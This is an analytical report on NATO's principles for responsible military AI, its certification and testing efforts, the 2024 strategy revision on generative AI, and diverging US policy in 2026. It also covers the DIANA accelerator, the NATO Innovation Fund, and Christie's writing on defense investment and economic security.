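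CEPA makes the opposite criticism and wants NATO to press ahead with autonomy. It notes that members' current systems are mostly in-the-loop, and calls for a united effort to standardize and regulate on-the-loop technology, helped by competitions for developers. Responsible development is one of its five policy areas, along with standardization, AI literacy, private innovation and interoperability, so CEPA does not reject the principles. But it would accept less human involvement than a government that wants a person to approve every strike. CSIS shares some of this concern, saying the principles must not weaken members' military competence.

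### The Data and AI Review Board

On October 13, 2022, defense ministers agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The Board's first task, according to NATO, was to write a certification standard for responsible AI, with quality controls and measures to reduce risk. The ministers also approved a plan for autonomous systems. In it, NATO says it will apply the principles to autonomous systems that use AI, partly through the Board.

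The Board's founding document, published by NATO, describes the certification as a "process standard", meaning that it covers how a team works. An assessor could check that the drone team had defined the use, documented its data and tested each update, but the certificate would not guarantee a particular error rate. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once it exists, and their project leaders periodically assess themselves against the principles. Allies, whose national forces have most of the military AI, may use the Board's tools but are not required to.

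The document also tells the Board not to create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. Christie had presented adoption and responsible use as supporting each other, and the document likewise says that responsible practices lead to more reliable and interoperable systems. But the warning implies that the two can sometimes conflict.

Work on the standard began on February 7, 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gives the end of that year as the deadline. In late November, David van Weel, the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, still expected it to be finished on time, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). The timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on November 30, 2026, lists the start of this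 work but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard without announcing it there. Either way, there is little public evidence that projects must pass checks based on the principles.

### Generative AI and the 2024 revision

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised strategy in July 2024. It keeps the six principles and makes only small changes to the four aims. The main reason for the revision was generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. NATO's summary says that the alliance must use these technologies "as soon as possible" where applicable, but that they raise significant safety concerns, particularly in military use. It also lists other new problems, such as a possible shortage of good public training data, the energy large models consume, and accountability when people and machines work as a team.

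Generative AI is hard to reconcile with the reliability principle. The revised strategy distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from general models with many purposes. The vehicle-recognition software performs one task that testers can define. A language model at headquarters may summarize drone reports, and an officer may later ask it which vehicle to attack first. One solution is to define and test each permitted use separately and block all others. This preserves the principle but gives up much of a general model's appeal, which is that users can give it tasks nobody planned for. The published summary does not resolve this conflict.

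The revision goes further on testing by calling for the main elements of an alliance-wide TEVV system, using test centers affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new technology. These centers should be able to determine whether an application is safe and follows the principles under different technical and operating conditions, which for the drone could include snow and jamming. According to the summary, NATO still needed to better understand which testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies existed.

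The revised strategy also calls for Allies to commit to "measurable steps" on adoption in NATO's defense planning process. For responsible use, it provides for standards, assessment templates and examples of good practice. An Ally's failure to meet its adoption commitments could therefore be seen, but nothing comparable would show whether it had followed the principles.

In March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia for uncrewed systems began its first campaign of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). This is a practical step toward common testing, though NATO's brief announcement does not mention the principles of responsible use. In 2025 the Allies had adopted a plan to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, partly by accepting more risk. Common tests could help them meet that deadline if one country accepted another's results. Without such an arrangement, a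 ministry short of time may be tempted to cut testing.

### The United States and the principles in 2026

NATO's website still listed all six principles at the end of November 2026. Their standing in the United States, which adopted its own principles before NATO did, is less certain. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research institute, argues that competition with China has led Washington to "cast aside many of the concerns" behind the NATO strategy. According to the brief, the United States now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europe focuses on integrating AI safely, transparently and accountably.

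The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 supports this reading. Defense One (2026) quotes its section on responsible AI, which promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. Hegseth also said the days of "equitable AI" were over. "Equitable" was the Pentagon's counterpart to NATO's bias mitigation principle, which the 2021 summary applies to traits such as gender and ethnicity, so the two policies now clearly differ on this principle.

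Reliability and governability have fared better. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, orders faster adoption but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to governability. Its definition of robustness goes further than NATO's reliability principle by covering conditions outside the intended ones. Commanders remain accountable, and agencies must develop standard TEVV methods. Under the memorandum, no company may be able to disable a system on which American forces depend. NATO's governability principle requires a way to switch a system off but does not specify who may do it.

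Nguyen and Horowitz, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, assessed the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself but doubts that the administration will carry out the parts about accountability. Nguyen, a former responsible AI chief at the National Security Agency, reads the memorandum as requiring speed and safeguards together, a view that resembles Christie's 2020 argument. The memorandum's text supports both experts, and ICDS is more persuasive about the administration's attitude to outside constraints than about its technical requirements.

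The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as summarized by the U.S. Department of War, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, proof of performance under realistic conditions, and consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI. The memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. In a letter to Hegseth, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could endanger allies as well as American troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgment.

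According to ICDS, European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the shared principles. If they can no longer rely on this, they will have to write the requirements into their contracts and test the weapons themselves. Testing requires access to the software and people who understand it.

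## From 2022: paying for defense innovation, and Christie's later work

The last obstacle in Christie's 2021 chapter, dealings with civilian technology companies, raises the question of how governments should pay for military AI. Christie points out that civilian firms dominate research spending and sales in AI, data analysis and robotics. In the 2022 article on defense cooperation, Christie contrasts these fields with aerospace, where military customers are still important. For decades armed forces have bought only a very small share of what the computing and semiconductor industries sell, and the same was happening with AI. A defense ministry can adapt to civilian products or pay a significant premium for military versions.

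Relying on civilian firms also carries a security risk. A start-up may have a dual-use product (one with both civilian and military uses) without knowing much about national security. If it is short of money, it may accept an investor who is acting for a rival government. Christie therefore wants governments to take both defensive and proactive measures. Defensive measures restrict technology exports, foreign investment and access to sensitive research. National governments mostly handle these, although the EU has a common framework for screening investments. Proactive measures bring public money, and private money from trusted sources, into the Allies' own companies. The two kinds of measures depend on each other, since a company that has to turn down a Chinese investor still needs funding.

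### From prizes to trusted investors

The chapter in the volume by Lucarelli and colleagues describes several proactive instruments, starting with the cheapest. Suppose a start-up sells software that finds damaged undersea cables in sonar images, and a navy thinks the software might also find mines.

The navy could begin with an innovation challenge, publishing the problem and inviting companies to propose solutions. The winner gets recognition, contacts with officials and sometimes a small payment. Two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the communications agency, already ran such challenges. The challenges cost little because companies value the NATO name and hope to become suppliers. Companies will lose that hope if winners rarely get contracts.

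An accelerator is a specialized agency that runs many competitions and gradually learns what companies can offer. Christie's example is Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which gave £36.8 million to 226 proposals in the 2018/19 financial year, an average of about £163,000 each. That would be enough for the sonar company to adapt a prototype, but not to equip and support a fleet.

State venture capital is available on a larger scale. The model is In-Q-Tel, which the CIA set up to invest in technology companies. In-Q-Tel is prepared to wait longer than ordinary venture capitalists, who look for profit, and it tries to change a company's development plans so that the company can later supply security agencies. The sonar company would keep selling to cable operators while adding the security features a navy requires.

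Christie compares this arrangement with two alternatives. If the state effectively took over the company, its growth would depend on government contracts and it would lose the discipline of commercial competition. If the state did nothing, the company might ignore military needs and later be unable to meet them. The reasoning is sensible, but Christie gives no figures for how many In-Q-Tel companies became regular suppliers. A small company may also struggle to serve both government and commercial customers, and the cable operators will probably pay sooner.

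The final instrument, the Pentagon's Trusted Capital Marketplace, combines funding with protection. Officials check investors for ties to rival powers and introduce those who pass to companies with sensitive technology. Christie expected some investors to give up such ties to qualify, whether for profit, out of patriotism or because their peers had done so. He acknowledged that profit would motivate them only if the defense market was large enough to make qualifying worthwhile. He also suggested a compatible marketplace covering several Allies. Investors from certain other countries could still put money into non-sensitive industries, which would show their governments that the West was not trying to end ordinary trade.

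### The transatlantic gap

Europe's market was much smaller than America's, as Christie's 2022 figures show.

| | United States | European Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2020 | $23.6 billion | $2 billion | 12 to 1 |
| Defense research and development | about €90 billion (fiscal 2021) | €8 billion (2020) | 11 to 1 |
| Share of the world's peer-reviewed AI publications, 2019 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 0.9 to 1 |

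The EU published slightly more peer-reviewed AI research than the United States, but the United States posted almost twice as many papers on a popular online archive. The EU's greater weakness was turning research into products, which Christie calls an old problem that neither national governments nor the EU had solved.

Christie warns that the defense figures are not fully comparable. The American total includes testing and evaluation, and he calculated it from the Pentagon's budget request for the following year, which reported growth of 5.1 percent. The EU total excludes Britain, which left the union in 2020. These problems affect the size of the gap but are unlikely to remove it, since the ratio would still be more than five to one even if half the American spending had no European equivalent.

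Based on these figures, Christie recommended that European governments greatly increase public and private investment and make full use of cooperation involving the United States. He saw a place for purely European programs, but wanted governments to prioritize those that complemented transatlantic ones.

### Two new instruments

NATO announced two programs of this kind in October 2021. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) involves every Ally, while the NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund that Allies may choose to join. Christie's former unit at NATO designed both. In 2020 he had been the unit's liaison with the staff of the American expert commission on AI, whose members included In-Q-Tel's chief executive and a former chief executive of the firm. His account of the programs is therefore well informed but not independent. Neither program had started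 work, so he describes what they were intended to do. For DIANA, he relies on interviews with the unit's staff.

DIANA was to have five functions. It would build a network of national test centers and accelerators. It would choose companies by competition and connect them with military users through that network. It would also teach companies about the defense sector, keep a database of trusted investors and match them with companies, and advise businesses and universities on defense innovation. The plan combined competitions, an accelerator and something like the trusted marketplace in one organization.

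The fund resembles In-Q-Tel. Seventeen Allies had joined by the time of the announcement, and they were to invest up to €1 billion over 15 years, or about €67 million a year, in companies working on AI, quantum technology and other advanced research. In Christie's figures, the gap between American and EU defense research spending was about €82 billion a year, so the fund could cover less than a thousandth of it, and not all of its money would go to AI.

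Christie expected the fund's participation to reassure private investors, because governments would share the risk and would have checked both the technology and the other investors. He did not claim that the fund would close the gap. To bring in even €1 billion a year, each euro from the fund would have to attract about 15 from other investors who would not otherwise have invested.

### DIANA's results

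DIANA opened its first three competitions in June 2023 and chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*. In March 2024 it expanded its network to 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centers in 28 countries. The companies receive grants without giving up any ownership. NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* also mentions mentors, trusted investors and contacts with military users, so most of the functions Christie listed now exist.

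The grants are small. In The Next Web's *How NATO is turning to startups to outpace its rivals* (2025), DIANA's chief operating officer, Jyoti Hirani-Driver, says each company receives €100,000 and spends six months in the program. That sum is a little over half of DASA's average in 2018/19. Hirani-Driver considers the introductions and test centers more valuable than the cash. Goldilock, a British company whose product physically disconnects critical infrastructure from a network, tested it at a military-grade cyber range in Estonia and can now show customers the result.

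A test report is useful to a company that wants to sell to several countries, but it does not mean that any of them has bought the product. Hirani-Driver measured success by whether companies eventually supplied armed forces directly, and in June 2025 she still described this as a hope for Lobster Robotics, a Dutch company that maps the seabed with underwater vehicles. NATO's description of DIANA gives the number of sites and test centers but not the number of products that armed forces have bought. Sifted's *Head of NATO tech accelerator departs amid broader tech turnover* (2025) reports that DIANA's managing director, Deeph Chana, also left in June 2025, after two years.

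### The fund's members, managers and investments

The fund grew from 17 members to 24 by March 2024. On November 21, 2026, Canada became the 25th member and the first from North America (Department of National Defence, *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund*, 2026). It had announced in 2023 that it intended to join (Dina, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*, 2026). Canada's €64.6 million contribution is close to what the fund was meant to spend in an average year, and brings the total to more than €1.1 billion. The United States and France are not members, and until Canada joined, every member except Türkiye was European. The fund is therefore a weaker example of transatlantic cooperation than Christie's recommendation might suggest.

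The NATO Innovation Fund's management has been unstable. Four of the five original partners, who choose the investments, left within about a year, according to *The €1bn NATO Innovation Fund loses another partner, hires two* (Sraders and Pratty, 2025). The start-up news site Sifted reports that one of them took legal action over pay, and that the chair, Klaus Hommels, moved to another role after questions about possible conflicts of interest. In a statement quoted by Sraders, the fund called suggestions of improper influence on its investments "categorically and demonstrably false".

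Some of the difficulty may come from how governments set up the fund. They committed the money first, then hired a board, then voted on the partners. A person familiar with the process told Sifted that it was "hard", partly because all the participating countries had to agree. NATO's consensus decision-making gives each government a say over its money, but it does not suit a business in which a few people have to choose companies quickly and work together for years.

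The fund has nevertheless made investments, and Verdict reports that the first four direct ones included Fractile, a London company designing chips to run large language models faster. Tech.eu's *NATO Innovation Fund (NIF)* lists nine companies and ten funding rounds between 2024 and November 2026, worth €365 million in total. This list is probably incomplete, because the investor directory F4 Fund also lists the fund in a €500 million round in June 2026 for STARK, which makes unmanned air, land and sea systems. These sums include other investors' money, so they do not show how much the fund paid or whether its participation persuaded anyone else to invest.

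### Money and contracts

Private investment has grown since Christie wrote. European start-ups in defense, security and resilience raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025, according to the NATO Innovation Fund (2026). The fund's average yearly budget is less than one percent of this, so it cannot have caused much of the increase unless its reassuring effect was very strong. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and higher defense budgets are more likely explanations. Europe remains far behind the United States, which in June 2026 still received 85 percent of defense technology funding in NATO countries, according to *AVP and Earlybird launch €500M European defence fund* (Dina, 2026). That is nearly six times as much as all the other Allies together, but it does not show an improvement on Christie's ratio of 12 to 1, because his ratio covered AI investment of every kind.

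People who run the programs have shifted their emphasis from funding to purchases. John Ridge, the fund's chief adoption officer, says what matters is whether start-ups turn funding into contracts and equipment that armed forces use. He asks European ministries to make it easier for start-ups to compete. Ari Jónsson, the fund's president, told the Department of National Defence that faster adoption was the next step. Early examples include a multi-year agreement, reported by F4 Fund, between Luxembourg's defense directorate and Uplift360, a composite-materials company in the fund's portfolio.

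NATO's leaders took up the same problem at their July 2026 summit in Ankara. They endorsed a package that includes a public list of the capabilities Allies need, an appeal to private investors, and help for companies that need factory space. According to NATO, they also launched a plan to invest more than $40 billion in defenses against drones over five years. That is about $8 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the fund's average annual budget. A start-up with a good chance of winning some of that business should find private investors without much help from a state fund. Christie saw the promise of future orders as a reason for companies to enter innovation challenges, but his 2022 recommendations emphasized the supply of capital more than what ministries would buy.

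Capital is still a constraint, at least for companies that have to build factories. According to the NATO Innovation Fund, Secretary General Mark Rutte said in Ankara that the capital available was "not nearly enough".

### Economic security and the United States

Christie's advice to cooperate closely with Washington assumed that the United States would remain Europe's "indispensable ally". That assumption had obvious support in 2022, because the United States accounted for about 70 percent of NATO's defense spending and the Allies in the EU for about 20 percent. In *The Economic Security Dilemma*, Christie and Wigell (2024) examined how governments use trade, investment and technology against rivals, and found the alliance poorly organized for such competition.

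A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Christie and Wigell distinguish two economic versions. In one, a state threatens a rival's access to food, energy or other essentials, and the rival may go to war to secure them, as Germany and Japan did in the twentieth century. In the other, a technologically advanced state tries to slow a rival's progress, for instance by restricting exports. Losing access to advanced technology does not threaten a country's survival in the short or medium term, so Christie and Wigell think it would be extraordinary for a government to go to war over it.

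The rival may mistake limited restrictions for the start of a wider campaign. Christie and Wigell therefore recommend credible signals that the restrictions will stay limited, and they interpret the Biden administration's assurances to China as such signals. This recommendation develops Christie's 2021 suggestion that a trusted marketplace should leave non-sensitive industries open. Such signals are less reassuring to a government that believes AI will decide future wars, because it may see access to advanced chips as a matter of survival too.

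Christie and Wigell also argue that the West has no economic counterpart to NATO. NATO members defend one another, but the EU makes trade policy as a bloc and can end up in disputes with the United States. Germany could build gas pipelines from Russia that harmed its neighbors' security. The Allies also have no general agreement on sharing the costs of economic security. The International Energy Agency comes close to one for oil, since its members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Christie and Wigell still thought that the United States and the EU tended to move in roughly the same direction.

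By the end of 2025 that was harder to maintain. Zuleeg (2025) names President Trump's "coercive trade tactics", Russia's use of energy and China's control of raw materials as reasons for Europe's concern with economic security in *The economics of economic security*. In *From strategy to doctrine*, a brief from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, García Bercero and Poitiers (2025) say that agreement with Washington had justified coordinating through the G7, but that the world has since "changed fundamentally". World Commerce Review reprinted the brief as *The next steps for European economic security*.

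Governments, like these analysts, have had reason to reconsider. In August 2026 an American official briefed the Allies on a continuing review of US forces in Europe, according to NATO's *Secretary General welcomes United States Under Secretary of War for Policy* (2026). A month later a British general took over NATO's joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, for the first time, after a decision to strengthen European leadership in the command structure (NATO (2026)). Europeans are preparing to do more themselves but have not given up on the alliance, and the United States still takes part in DIANA.

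Doubts about Washington strengthen Christie's case for more European investment. They also weaken the case for giving transatlantic programs priority over European ones, because a country that relies on one partner for technology gives that partner leverage. The trusted marketplace has a similar weakness, since it was designed to keep out investors from rival powers and does not protect against pressure from an ally. But Europe cannot quickly replace the United States, which attracts 85 percent of the funding, so for some years cooperation with American companies may be the only way to get certain technologies.

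### Later posts and publications

After leaving NATO, Christie founded the firm AI Policy Consulting and became a senior fellow at the Prague Security Studies Institute, which hired him to advise on AI in defense and to study the presence of Chinese companies. In 2022 he joined the Finnish Institute of International Affairs to work on geoeconomics, the use of economic means for foreign policy goals. There he studied the role of companies and ways to measure and model a state's geoeconomic power. In 2023 he received a joint doctorate in economics and in social and military sciences from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Belgium's Royal Military Academy.

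Christie and Wigell published another article, *The geoeconomic security dilemma* (2025), on a London School of Economics website about European politics. Christie has since left the Finnish institute. He has also been political affairs director at Hypersonica, a European defense and aerospace company. The College of Europe now lists him as managing director for North-West Europe at the Economic Security Forum, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Geoeconomics*, and adjunct professor of defense economics at Sciences Po in Paris. He appears to have published little or nothing specifically about AI between 2024 and 2026, so his views on generative AI and the later record of DIANA and the fund are not publicly known.
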